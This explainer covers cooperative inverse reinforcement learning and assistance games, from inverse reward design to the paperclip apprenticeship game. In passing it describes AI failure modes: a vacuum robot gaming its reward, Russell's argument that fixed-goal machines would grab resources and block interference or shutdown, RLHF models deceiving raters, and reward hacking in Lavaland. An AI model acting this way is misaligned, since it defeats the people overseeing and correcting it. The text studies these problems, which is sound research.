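# Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning: alignment as a game with hidden human preferences

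## Why build a machine that is uncertain about its objective?

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model of a person and a machine working towards what the person wants, when only the person knows what that is. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed it as a formal definition of the value alignment problem, which is how to make an autonomous system's objective agree with the values of the people around it. CIRL is the simplest of a family of models called assistance games, in which a human and a machine share the human's reward but the machine does not know that reward at the start. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the paper, later made the idea the centre of his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

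### Objectives that go wrong

The 2016 paper opens with two cases of a misstated objective. In the first, King Midas wishes for everything he touches to turn to gold, gets exactly that, and is ruined. In the second, from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, a designer rewards a robot vacuum cleaner each time it cleans up dirt. The robot earns nothing more once the floor is clean, so it earns the most by repeatedly dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The robot plans correctly, but the designer rewarded the act of cleaning when the household wanted a clean floor. Rewarding a clean floor would remove this loophole but create others. For example, a capable robot could lock out children with muddy shoes to keep the floor clean.

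As early as 1960, Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* that people had better be sure they have given the machine the purpose they really desire, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* quotes this warning in shortened form. Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also retold "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death.

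The shortened quotation mostly omits a condition in Wiener's full sentence. He was describing machines that act so quickly and irrevocably that nobody has the information to intervene before the action is complete. When people can intervene, a wrong purpose is a nuisance they can correct. Wiener attributed the problem to incomplete communication about a common purpose between two agencies foreign to each other. CIRL applies that diagnosis almost literally by making the communication part of the problem the machine has to solve.

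### The basic concepts, in one kitchen

For example, a robot might work in a kitchen with one person, who wants either coffee or tea in the morning. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, such as where the jars are and what is in the cup. An *action* is something the robot can do, such as brewing coffee, brewing tea or asking the person which they want. A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action based on what the robot has observed. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, possibly with some randomness, the set-up is a Markov decision process (MDP).

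A *reward function* gives a number to each state and action. Say that the right drink is worth 10, the wrong drink 0, and a question −1, because it interrupts the person's morning. The agent tries to make the sum of its rewards large, with *discounting*: each step of delay multiplies a reward by a factor γ between 0 and 1, so the sum is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, the right drink served now counts 10, and the right drink served one step later counts 9.

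The robot does not know whether the person wants coffee or tea. Its *belief* is a probability distribution over the possibilities, here one half each. It revises that belief using *Bayes' rule*, multiplying the probability of each possibility by how likely the new observation would be if that possibility were true, then rescaling the results so that they add up to one. The robot also has a *human model*, its assumption about how people act given what they want. Here it assumes that a person who wants coffee opens the left-hand cupboard with probability 0.9, and a person who wants tea opens it with probability 0.3. When the person opens that cupboard, coffee gets 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and tea gets 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. After rescaling, the robot's belief in coffee is 0.75.

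A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) models one agent acting over time without seeing the whole state of the world. The kitchen example is a POMDP if we treat the person's preference as a hidden part of the state. A good policy for a POMDP has to consider both an action's reward and the information it reveals. At even odds, making coffee immediately gives an average reward of 5. Asking gives a reward of −1 and, if the answer is truthful, leads to the right drink one step later, which is worth 9. The total is 8, so the robot should ask. If its belief that the person wants coffee is 0.75, making coffee immediately is worth 7.5, so asking is still slightly better. A second independent sighting of the same kind raises the belief to 0.9 and the value of making coffee immediately to 9, so the robot should then make coffee without asking.

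The robot asks because its calculation favors asking, not because anyone programmed it to be polite or cautious. It stops asking once it is more than 0.8 confident in one drink.

### Learning a reward function by watching

The kitchen example is unrealistically simple because its designer listed by hand the two things a person might want. For most tasks nobody can write such a list with confidence, so it would help if a machine could work out a reward function from what people do. Russell (1998) posed this problem, now called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. IRL starts from behaviour and looks for the reward function, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and finds behaviour that earns a lot of reward.

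Ng and Russell, quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, favour learning the reward function over copying behaviour because it is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". If somebody moves the kettle to the other side of the kitchen, a machine that copies a sequence of arm movements pours water on the counter, but knowing that the person wants coffee is still just as useful.

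Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave three algorithms, the last for the realistic case in which the observer has only a finite set of recorded behaviour. They also identified a persistent problem they called degeneracy, which is that many reward functions fit any given behaviour. For example, a reward function that is zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because all actions then do equally well. To choose among the candidates, they used heuristics that favour the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. A computer can find such a function efficiently, but the choice depends on the heuristics, because the behaviour alone does not single out one reward function.

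*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which developers use to train language models, also derives a reward function from people. Raters compare several of a model's outputs and mark the better one, a second network learns to assign scores that predict those judgements, and developers then train the first model to produce outputs that score highly. RLHF therefore learns from people's judgements of the machine's work, whereas IRL learns from people's own behaviour. In the simplest version, developers freeze the second network before the final stage, so the model then optimises a fixed objective that includes any errors the raters or the second network introduced.

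IRL suggests a simple approach to alignment, which is to watch people, infer their reward function, and act on it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find two faults in this. The first is that a robot that adopts the human reward function as its own will try to get coffee for itself. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, Hadfield-Menell described a robot that watches someone's morning routine and naively optimises what it infers, so it washes its own face and then tries to drink coffee. The person would like the robot to have the coffee ready while they wash their face. He called this a minor matter, and it can be fixed simply by making the robot's objective reward for the human rather than for itself.

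IRL's other, deeper fault is that it assumes an *expert demonstration*, meaning that the human maximises reward as if no robot were watching. Someone who makes coffee efficiently in front of a silent robot teaches it rather badly. A person who cared about the robot's progress would explain the steps, show it where the spare coffee is, and warn it about leaving the pot on the heating plate. The robot might ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or try making a cup under guidance and get it wrong. Standard IRL does not allow for any of this. In the interview, Hadfield-Menell added that under IRL a person cannot even use language to tell the machine what they want, because the machine would take the sentences as a demonstration of how to talk.

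This second complaint depends on the claim that people act differently when a learner is watching and they care how it will behave later. Ordinary life makes this plausible, and the 2016 paper also derives it mathematically for certain games.

### Helping with a hidden goal

A separate line of work had already dealt with the coffee fault. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) studied assistants that help a person whose goal they cannot see. In each episode, the person first picks a goal from a finite set, such as dishes to cook or folders to find on a computer. The person and the assistant then take turns acting. The assistant sees the state of the world and the person's actions, and has to infer the goal from them. All rewards are defined from the person's point of view, so the assistant gets no reward for cooking itself dinner.

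The formal name is a *hidden-goal MDP*, which is a POMDP where the only unseen part of the state is the goal, and the goal stays fixed for the whole episode. Fern and his co-authors proved that in the worst case this problem is as hard as a general POMDP, even when the assistant's actions have predictable effects. It is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class. They called the hard cases pathological, though, because the person's actions in them reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late for the assistant to use the information. They used approximate methods to build assistants for two game-like environments and for finding folders on a computer desktop, and reported that the assistants substantially reduced users' effort in all three.

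A hidden-goal MDP differs from CIRL in how it treats the person. It takes the person's policy as given, alongside the laws by which the world changes. That policy need not be a good one, and the assistant can start with a rough estimate of it and improve the estimate by observation. But the person remains part of the environment, something for the assistant to predict. In CIRL the person is a second decision-maker, who can choose an action because of what it will teach the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues regard the hidden-goal MDP as a special case of CIRL and single out this treatment of the human as the key difference. A model that fixes the person's policy in advance can include a person who happens to teach, but it cannot explain their reason for teaching.

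### Russell's three principles

*Human Compatible* turns the idea into a general proposal for AI. Its three principles are meant for the people who design machines, not as code to install. Russell restates them in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The first reads: "The machine's only objective is to maximize the realization of human preferences." This leaves the machine no interests of its own, not even in its survival, except where they serve somebody's preferences. The second reads: "The machine is initially uncertain about what those preferences are." In the book, Russell asks that the machine give every logically possible preference some probability, however small. Under Bayes' rule, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The third reads: "The ultimate source of information about human preferences is human behaviour."

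"Preferences" and "behaviour" have broader meanings here than in everyday speech. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, defines human objectives as "preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability attached to each, and a complete future is the whole course of events, as far ahead as anyone might care about. A preference for coffee over tea is a tiny fragment of a preference of this kind. Behaviour includes what people say, request, permit, build and leave undone, and even their social structures. Attributing a ranking of whole futures to a person is a strong assumption, and much of the criticism of the framework starts from this assumption. Russell lists changing preferences and conflicts between different people's preferences among the open problems.

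Russell criticises what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people define an objective and the machine pursues it. He traces this model to a long tradition, from Aristotle's remark that we deliberate about means and not ends to the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions can be treated as maximising the expected value of some numerical function. In that tradition, an agent is intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. Russell thinks this is a perfectly good definition for humans, who are entitled to pursue their own objectives, but argues that it was a mistake to apply it to machines, whose objectives people have to write down.

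Russell argues that outside artificial settings such as a game of Go, people have very little chance of writing down their objectives completely and correctly. Mistakes in the objective become worse as the machine becomes more capable. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed goal has reason to acquire resources and block attempts to interfere. This is true even if the machine is not conscious and has only the goal that people gave it. Russell therefore concludes that it is irrational for people to deploy machines with fixed objectives when there is a significant chance that those objectives differ from their own.

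His present-day example is the software that selects content on social media. He says that when it is told to maximise clicks, it learns to change users so that their clicks are easier to predict. If true, this is a case of the failure he describes, but the support he cites is thin, a 2019 *Wired* article that he co-wrote. He says only that the effect may feed political polarisation. His general argument does not depend on this example.

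Russell argues that uncertainty about the objective matters when a machine can learn more about it. If no further evidence can ever arrive, the machine can average over the possibilities without changing its behaviour. A robot at even odds between coffee and tea, for example, will act as if each drink were definitely worth 5. Once the robot can learn more, the two cases differ. A robot certain that both drinks are worth 5 has no reason to ask which one the person prefers, since asking carries a penalty of 1 and a step's delay, with no benefit. It guesses, and the person gets 5 on average, whereas the uncertain robot would ask and secure 8. Russell therefore sees the main difference between his model and the standard one as the flow of information about preferences from people to the machine while it is running. The standard model is the extreme case in which people can state the objective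 completely and nothing remains to be learned. The same uncertainty is also meant to give a machine a reason to let people switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell has been more reserved than Russell about the practical implications of assistance games. He told AXRP that they are first of all an analytical tool, and that building current technology as the solution to one would not by itself meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe. He thought the methods then available for tracking uncertainty were not good enough for systems powerful enough to pose that risk.

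### What is fixed and what is uncertain

In CIRL, a robot that is "uncertain about its objective" still has a fixed aim, which is to maximize the human's reward. It is uncertain only about what that reward is. The kitchen robot that asks on Monday and brews coffee unprompted on Friday has the same aim on both days, and only its belief about the reward has changed. The 2016 model also treats the human's reward function as fixed, known to the human and gradually learned by the robot.

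Economists study a similar arrangement as the principal–agent problem, in which an employer tries to get good work out of an employee who has their own desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their robot has no such desires, so misalignment comes entirely from what the human knows and the robot does not. This simplifies the problem by assuming that the robot already has the right aim, and it leaves open how engineers would build such a robot.

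## How does the game with hidden preferences work?

In the kitchen example, the person opened cupboards with fixed probabilities and only the robot made decisions. In a CIRL game, the person and the robot both make decisions, and they get the same reward.

### The definition

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a CIRL game as a two-player Markov game with identical payoffs. A Markov game is an MDP with more than one player, so the next state depends on the current state and on everybody's actions. They write the game as a tuple:

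M = ⟨S, {Aᴴ, Aᴿ}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

The superscripts H and R stand for the human and the robot, and R on its own is the reward function.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| S | the possible states of the world | where the jars are, what is in the cup |
| Aᴴ | the human's actions | open the left cupboard, open the right cupboard, do neither |
| Aᴿ | the robot's actions | brew coffee, brew tea, ask, wait |
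| T | the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions | brewing fills the cup |
| Θ | the possible values of the reward parameter θ | coffee, tea |
| R | the reward for a state and a pair of actions, given θ | 10 for the right drink, 0 for the wrong one, −1 for a question |
| P₀ | the joint probability of the starting state and θ | an empty cup, with each drink equally likely |
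| γ | the discount factor | 0.9 |

The game begins with a random draw of a starting state s₀ and a parameter θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ. At each step t, both players see the state sₜ and choose their actions at the same time. Both then receive the reward R(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) and see what the other did, and T produces the next state. The parameter θ stays the same throughout the game.

The robot's policy maps the full history of states and actions so far to an action, and the human's policy does the same with θ as an additional input. The history does not include the rewards. The robot "receives" a reward only in the sense that it counts towards the robot's score, which the robot cannot see during play. If it could, it would learn θ from the first cup it served, because the reward would be 10 or 0 depending on θ.

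The value of a pair of policies is the expected discounted sum of the shared reward,

E[ R(s₀, aᴴ₀, aᴿ₀; θ) + γR(s₁, aᴴ₁, aᴿ₁; θ) + γ²R(s₂, aᴴ₂, aᴿ₂; θ) + … ],

where the average runs over the values of θ as well as over chance events in the world.

The parameter θ can be any information that encodes the shared goal, as *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) notes. For a programming assistant, θ might be the set of tests that the finished program should pass.

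### What both players know

θ is the only thing the robot doesn't know. It knows the list Θ of possible values, the prior probability of each, the form of the reward function, and how actions change the world. The kitchen robot knows what each outcome is worth and has to find out only which drink is right. If the person found questions five times as annoying as the reward function specifies, the robot could never learn this, because no value in Θ represents it. The designer has to put every such possibility into Θ beforehand.

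Because P₀ is a joint distribution over the starting state and θ, the starting state can be evidence about θ. For example, a used teapot beside the kettle could make it more likely that the human wants tea, before anybody has moved. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), defines the game slightly differently, with separate distributions for the starting state and θ, which removes this source of evidence.

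The game assumes that the human knows θ exactly from the first step, but people sometimes have to try something, such as a new dish, to find out whether they like it. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) drops this assumption. In its model, the person faces something like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and has to learn by trial which is best, while a robot watches and helps. In simulations, when the robot had a correct model of how the person learned, it improved the results of all four imperfect learning strategies tested. When the robot assumed that the person already knew the best machine and only made occasional slips, the results could be worse than with no robot.

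Both players also see the whole state of the world, so θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other does not. This makes the game much easier to solve. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (2025) studies games without this assumption.

### From two players to one planner

Computing the best pair of policies for a cooperative game with private information generally means solving a *decentralised* POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. This is a POMDP with several actors who share a reward but make different observations.

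Dec-POMDPs are much harder to solve than ordinary POMDPs. Suppose two rescue workers search different floors of a building, and each privately sees one of two things at every step. After 20 steps, each worker has one of 2²⁰ (about a million) possible histories, and a good plan needs an action for each history. The best action for one worker also depends on what the other has probably seen and what the other believes about the first. The problem is NEXP-complete, and general algorithms for it take doubly exponential time, meaning the exponent itself grows exponentially.

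A CIRL game avoids most of this because the only private information is θ, which the human knows and the robot does not. This lets Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors use a construction from control theory by Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis. The construction adds an imaginary third party, the *coordinator*, who plans for both players but does not know θ. The coordinator sees only the states and actions, which both players also see.

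At each step, the coordinator does the following:

1. It looks at the current state and at its belief about θ.
2. It gives the robot an action.
3. It gives the human a *decision rule*, which lists an action for every possible value of θ.
4. The human looks up the true θ in the rule and takes the action listed there.
5. The coordinator sees that action and updates its belief.

In the kitchen, one possible rule is "open the left cupboard if you want coffee and the right cupboard if you want tea". If the human then opens the left cupboard, the coordinator's belief in coffee goes from 0.5 to 1. Under another possible rule, "open the left cupboard whatever you want", the same action leaves the belief at 0.5. In general, the coordinator discards every value of θ for which the rule lists an action other than the one taken, and rescales the probabilities of the rest. How much an action reveals therefore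 depends on what the human would have done with other preferences.

The coordinator is fictitious, but adding it doesn't change what the players can achieve. The coordinator can reproduce any pair of policies from the original game. After a given shared history, the human's policy depends only on θ, so it is already a decision rule that the coordinator can issue. The coordinator has also seen everything the robot has seen, so it can work out the robot's next action. Conversely, each player sees everything the coordinator sees, so each can do the coordinator's calculation privately and follow its own part of the result.

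By Theorem 1, any CIRL game can be converted into a single-actor POMDP whose hidden state space has size |S| × |Θ|, and for any policy pair in the game, some policy in the POMDP earns the same sum of discounted rewards. A game with 1,000 world states and 10 values of θ becomes a POMDP with 10,000 states. In a general Dec-POMDP, the same construction has to include each actor's whole observation history in the hidden state. After 20 steps, the two rescue workers would have about a trillion possible combinations of histories.

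Corollary 1 follows from the standard result that an optimal policy for a POMDP needs only the current belief, not the history that produced it. The coordinator and the robot have the same evidence, so they have the same belief about θ. There is therefore an optimal policy pair in which the robot's action depends only on the current state and its belief, and the human's action depends only on the state, the robot's belief and θ.

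The policy in the corollary is harder for the person, who has to keep track of what the robot currently believes. They have seen everything the robot has seen, so they have the information they need, but they would have to do the robot's Bayesian arithmetic in their head. The robot's belief is also correct only if it knows the human's decision rule. The reduction guarantees this, because one planner chooses both the human's and the robot's policies.

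### What remains expensive

The reduction shrinks the state space but greatly enlarges the set of actions. The coordinator now chooses a rule that gives the human's action for each value of θ, so the number of possible rules is the number of human actions raised to the power of the number of values of θ.

With 3 human actions and 10 values of θ, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible rules at each step. If the robot also has 3 actions, the coordinator has 177,147 combinations to consider. Adding an eleventh value of θ triples the number of combinations.

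Hadfield-Menell's thesis illustrates the growth with a small cooking game. A human and a robot make either a sandwich or tomato soup, and at each step each of them prepares bread, meat or tomatoes, or does nothing. A planner that takes the human's behaviour as given has 4 robot actions to compare, while the coordinator has 4 × 4² = 64 combinations, even with only two recipes. (The thesis prints 32, but its formula gives 64.)

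Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in 2016 that the reduced problem may still be very hard, since POMDPs are difficult even with few actions. Later algorithms avoid listing most of the rules by working out the human's best action separately for each value of θ. The theorem's more lasting use is to justify methods that track the robot's belief and ignore the rest of the history.

### An agreed plan or a best response

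An optimal policy pair is the best the two players could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ. In a real kitchen, the person and the robot haven't coordinated in advance. The robot's designer controls the robot's policy and can at most influence the person's, so a more realistic goal is often the robot's *best response*, the policy that gets the most reward against a given human policy.

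An example with two drinks shows the difference. Suppose that opening a cupboard carries no penalty, and that the human and robot have agreed that the left cupboard means coffee and the right one means tea. The robot waits one step, sees which cupboard the human opens, and serves the right drink for a discounted reward of 9. No pair of policies can do better, because on the first step the robot doesn't know which drink the human wants, and guessing would earn 5 on average.

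Now suppose there is no agreement, and the person has the habits described earlier, so an open left cupboard is only partial evidence of coffee. Waiting to see one cupboard open is worth only about 7.5, even if the robot can still ask afterwards. The robot's best response to this person is to ask immediately, which is worth 8, less than the agreed plan.

The person and the robot must follow the same agreement. "Right for coffee, left for tea" works as well as the opposite rule, but if the person follows one and the robot assumes the other, the robot serves the wrong drink every time and earns 0. "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2016) leaves this coordination problem for future work. It describes programming both players to follow one plan as "clearly infeasible in reality", but suggests that the calculation might help in training people to be better teachers.

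Two policies can also be best responses to each other without being optimal. If the robot ignores cupboards and always asks, the person has no reason to prefer opening one cupboard over the other. If the person opens cupboards at random, the robot has no reason to look. Neither can gain by changing alone, so they get 8 when they could get 9. Hadfield-Menell proves in his thesis that such pairs exist. In his example, a demonstrator could signal through the choice between two equally good routes but picks one at random.

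The optimal pair of policies is still a useful benchmark. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a version of the game that the same two players repeat many times. They define "assistance regret" as the gap between the reward the players receive and the reward they would have received with the best joint policies in hindsight.

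### The assistance POMDP

Once the human's policy is fixed, the game becomes an ordinary one-actor problem in which θ is the hidden part of the state. The robot learns about θ by observing the human's actions, which also change the world with known probabilities. Laidlaw and colleagues call this an *assistance POMDP* and credit the equivalence to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning*, a 2020 paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues. The robot chooses only among its own actions, so in the example with 3 actions each and 10 values of θ, it has 3 options per step instead of the coordinator's 177,147.

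The kitchen example in the previous section is an assistance POMDP, and so is the hidden-goal MDP of Fern and his co-authors. An assistance POMDP has to be given a model of how the human behaves, and the robot's policy is only a best response to that model.

Laidlaw and colleagues simplify further by assuming that the human's action depends only on the state and θ. They cite the 2016 paper for the claim that some optimal human policy has this form. Corollary 1 of that paper supports only a weaker claim, in which the human's action may also depend on the robot's belief. A person who ignores that belief may keep explaining something the robot already knows.

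### What is gained by learning and acting together

Shah and his co-authors used the assistance POMDP to ask why anyone should prefer assistance to *reward learning*, the more common approach. Shah explained the comparison on the podcast TalkRL. A reward-learning system has two modules. One interacts with the human to estimate the reward function, and this estimate may be a probability distribution over several candidates. The other uses the estimate to maximise expected reward. In an assistance POMDP, a single policy does both jobs, and it learns about θ only because learning helps it act better later.

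His main example is a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice. Alice is at the office and cannot be reached, and the robot does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. All three pies have the same crust, so the assistive robot can plan to make the crust now, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A two-module system cannot represent this plan, because the robot starts acting before it has finished learning, and its later actions depend on an answer it does not have yet.

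Assistance also affects which questions are worth asking. A household robot trying to learn all of θ might ask when its owner likes to eat dinner, what colour they would paint the house, and where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars, since each answer would tell it something about θ. But a robot that plans its questions and actions together can predict that the answer to the Martian question will probably never affect what it does, so it can put off asking until there is some sign of Martians.

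The other benefit Shah described is learning from what the person is already doing. For example, an assistive robot sees someone collecting ingredients for a pie and gets out the mixing bowl and the egg beater. It can help with that pie if it already knows enough about kitchens to guess correctly from the first few ingredients, whereas a reward-learning robot could watch a whole pie being made and then help with the next one.

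Reward learning is the special case of assistance in which all the communication happens in a first phase and the robot does all its useful work in a second phase, with no further chance to learn. Assistance has advantages over reward learning when the robot can keep learning while it works. These advantages are largest in tasks where useful work can begin early or where important questions only come up later, and there are none if the person can specify the task fully at the start.

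Shah said that the paper compares mathematically optimal agents and does not address how to build them. He also distinguished what a system does from how developers train it. Developers could use human feedback to train a system that behaves like an assistant in this sense, so the comparison is not an argument against training with human feedback.

Laidlaw and colleagues argue that assistance games remove RLHF's incentive to deceive. In RLHF, a model can score well by fooling the people who rate it, because their ratings determine its reward. In an assistance game, the robot's score depends on the true θ, so it scores lower for a misleading answer that pleases the person but leaves them worse off. The argument assumes that the robot solves the game with a correct model of the human. If its model is wrong, it can still mistake a fooled person for a satisfied one.

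### Why the robot needs no contract

The 2016 definition calls the human the "principal" and the robot the "agent", after the principal–agent problem in economics, where it is notoriously easy for the principal to reward the wrong thing. One example that Hadfield-Menell's thesis takes from Kerr's 1975 paper "On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B" is organised cheating at universities, where students earn rewards for grades while society hopes they will acquire knowledge.

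In a typical economic model of a principal and an agent, the agent has the private information. An employee knows how hard they worked, but the employer sees only the results. In CIRL, the human is the principal and has the private information. An employee might pretend to misunderstand an instruction to avoid a tedious job, but the CIRL robot has nothing to gain from this because it shares the human's reward. The shared reward also gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, without separate payment, whenever doing so raises that reward on balance.

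However, this works only if the robot's payoff is the human's reward. In practice, engineers write down a substitute, and a machine that maximises it is in the same position as an employee with a badly designed bonus scheme. Hadfield-Menell calls this the "principal–agent alignment problem" in his thesis.

### Treating a stated reward as evidence

One response is to let people write down a reward function but have the machine treat it as evidence of what they want, not as the exact objective. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) take this approach in *Inverse Reward Design*, using the stated reward as an observation in the same way that IRL uses behaviour. Other models, such as the one in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), also have an unknown true reward and a stated approximation to it, but their agent simply optimises the approximation.

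In one example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass lawns, so she writes a reward function that rewards reaching the target and scores dirt above grass. She never thinks about lava. If the deployed robot meets lava, the reward function assigns it an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive straight into it.

*Inverse reward design* (IRD) starts from the assumption that Alice is likely to write down a reward function if it produces good behaviour in the environment she had in mind. "Good" here means good according to what she truly wants. Call the true reward weights w, her stated weights v, and the training environment M. Each possible route ξ has a list of features φ(ξ), such as how many squares of grass it crosses, and its true reward is the weighted sum w·φ(ξ). The probability that Alice states v is then

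P(v | w, M) ∝ exp( β · E[ w·φ(ξ) ] ),

where the average is over the routes that a robot given v would take in M. The parameter β says how good a designer Alice is. At β = 0 her stated reward is random and carries no information, and as β grows it becomes almost certain that she picked one of the best available. Bayes' rule turns this around to give a belief about w:

P(w | v, M) ∝ P(v | w, M) · P(w).

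The training environment has no lava, so the weight on lava doesn't affect any route in it. Suppose the true weight could be −10, 0 or +10, with equal prior probability. Alice's stated reward is equally likely in all three cases, so the robot's belief about lava doesn't change, even if she states a weight of 0. The robot does learn about dirt and grass, because their weights affect the training routes.

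This uncertainty alone does not keep the robot out of the lava. Suppose a shortcut across one square of lava saves two steps, worth 1 each. The average lava weight is 0, so the shortcut gains 2 on average, and a robot that maximises expected reward takes it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine IRD with *risk-averse* planning, which gives extra weight to bad possibilities. In the worst case the shortcut's reward is 2 − 10 = −8, so the risk-averse robot goes round. To avoid the lava, a standard CIRL robot, which maximises expected reward, would need either a prior that lava is probably bad or a chance to ask the human.

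They tested the combination in a grid world called Lavaland. The robot avoided lava even when Alice had built no lava detector and the robot had to reason from raw sensor features. It also avoided a form of reward hacking. In training, two sensors always agreed about where the target was, and Alice's reward relied on one of them. In the test, some squares registered as the target on one sensor and as grass on the other. A robot that took the reward literally went to those squares, while the IRD robot went to a target on which both sensors agreed.

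The exact calculation takes a lot of compute. To know how likely v was, the robot has to compare it with every other reward function Alice could have written, and each comparison requires solving a planning problem. One approximation is to sample a limited number of alternatives. Another is to work out how a robot would behave in training under v, treat that behaviour as if Alice had demonstrated it β times, and run IRL on those demonstrations.

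IRD fits naturally inside CIRL, because writing down a reward function is one more thing a human can do that reveals θ. Carroll (2018) argues in *Overview of current AI Alignment Approaches* that all the approaches he surveys can be cast as instances of CIRL. They differ in what the human does and in what the robot assumes about why the human does it. He also points out that IRD is limited by its need for a person who can write a nearly optimal reward for the training environment. For a task like running an economy, even that may be impossible without a simulator.

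In two follow-ups, the designer gives the robot more information. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) lets the robot ask the designer further questions after seeing the first stated reward. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment instead of one that works in all of them. The robot then multiplies the likelihoods together to form a single belief about the true reward. Hadfield-Menell's thesis reports a study of this method with five terrain types. Writing separate rewards tended to work better than writing a joint one when each environment contained three or four of the five types. The advantage was clearest in how easy people found the method. With two types or all five, the methods did about equally well.

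Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that, given the true reward, the designer's choices in different environments are independent. But a designer who forgets about noise in one environment will probably forget about it in the others. The robot would then count a single oversight several times, as if each repetition were independent evidence that the designer does not mind noise.

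## How do the human and the robot behave when they play well?

People can tell a robot about θ by writing down a reward function, but their actions also give it information about θ. A human who plays well will therefore sometimes give up a little reward to teach the robot something that lets it earn more later. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this with a game about office supplies small enough to solve by hand.

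### Paperclips and staples

A person wants some mixture of paperclips and staples, and the robot doesn't know which they value more. The parameter θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight they put on paperclips, so p paperclips and q staples are worth

θp + (1 − θ)q.

Only paperclips matter when θ = 1, and only staples matter when θ = 0. The robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

The game has two turns. In the *learning phase*, the human makes two items while the robot watches. In the *deployment phase*, the robot makes a batch on its own and the game ends. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a game with these two phases an apprenticeship game. The options, written as (paperclips, staples), are:

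| | Paperclips only | Some of each | Staples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 2) |
| Robot | (90, 0) | (50, 50) | (0, 90) |

When the robot's turn comes, it will get no more evidence about θ, so it only has to do as well as possible on average over its belief. By Theorem 2 of the 2016 paper, the robot's optimal policy in the deployment phase is to maximise reward for the mean value of θ. This works in this game because the reward is linear in θ, so the average value of 90 paperclips is 90 times the average θ.

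For example, suppose the human makes two staples when θ is below 1/3, one of each when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and two paperclips when it is higher. A robot that knows this rule and sees two staples believes that θ is between 0 and 1/3, with a mean of 1/6. Ninety staples are then worth 75 on average, compared with 50 for the mixed batch and 15 for the paperclips. The robot makes the staples, as it would if it were certain that θ was 1/6.

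Now suppose the human gives an expert demonstration, choosing the two items that are worth the most in themselves. Two paperclips are worth 2θ, two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), and one of each is always worth 1. The expert therefore makes two paperclips if θ is above 0.5 and two staples if it is below 0.5. The expert makes one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5, where all three options tie.

A robot that expects the human to act as an expert sees two paperclips and concludes that θ is in the upper half of the range, with a mean of 0.75. It makes 90 paperclips. If it sees two staples, it makes 90 staples. If it sees one of each, it concludes that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each. This is worth 50, while 90 of either kind would be worth 45.

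A human who knows that the robot reasons this way can work out the total value of each choice:

- Two paperclips lead to 90 more, for a total of 2θ + 90θ = 92θ.
- Two staples lead to 90 more, for a total of 92(1 − θ).
- One of each leads to 50 more of each, for a total of 1 + 50 = 51.

One of each is best when neither 92θ nor 92(1 − θ) exceeds 51, which means θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.446 to 0.554).

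When θ = 0.49, an expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot follows with 90 staples worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. A human who makes one of each produces items worth only 1, but the robot then makes a batch worth 50, for a total of 51. Making one of each lowers the value of the human's items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's by 4.1.

### Why expert demonstrations are not optimal

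Theorem 3 states the general result. There are apprenticeship games in which an expert demonstration is not the human's best response to a robot that expects expert demonstrations. If πᴱ is the expert's policy and br(π) is the best response to a policy π, then in these games

br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ.

The inner br is the robot's best response to an expert, which is to use IRL and then act on the mean θ. The outer br is the human's best response to that robot. If designers build a robot on the assumption that people demonstrate like experts, a well-informed user has a reason to demonstrate differently. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tell them to expect this from experienced users, because wrong assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

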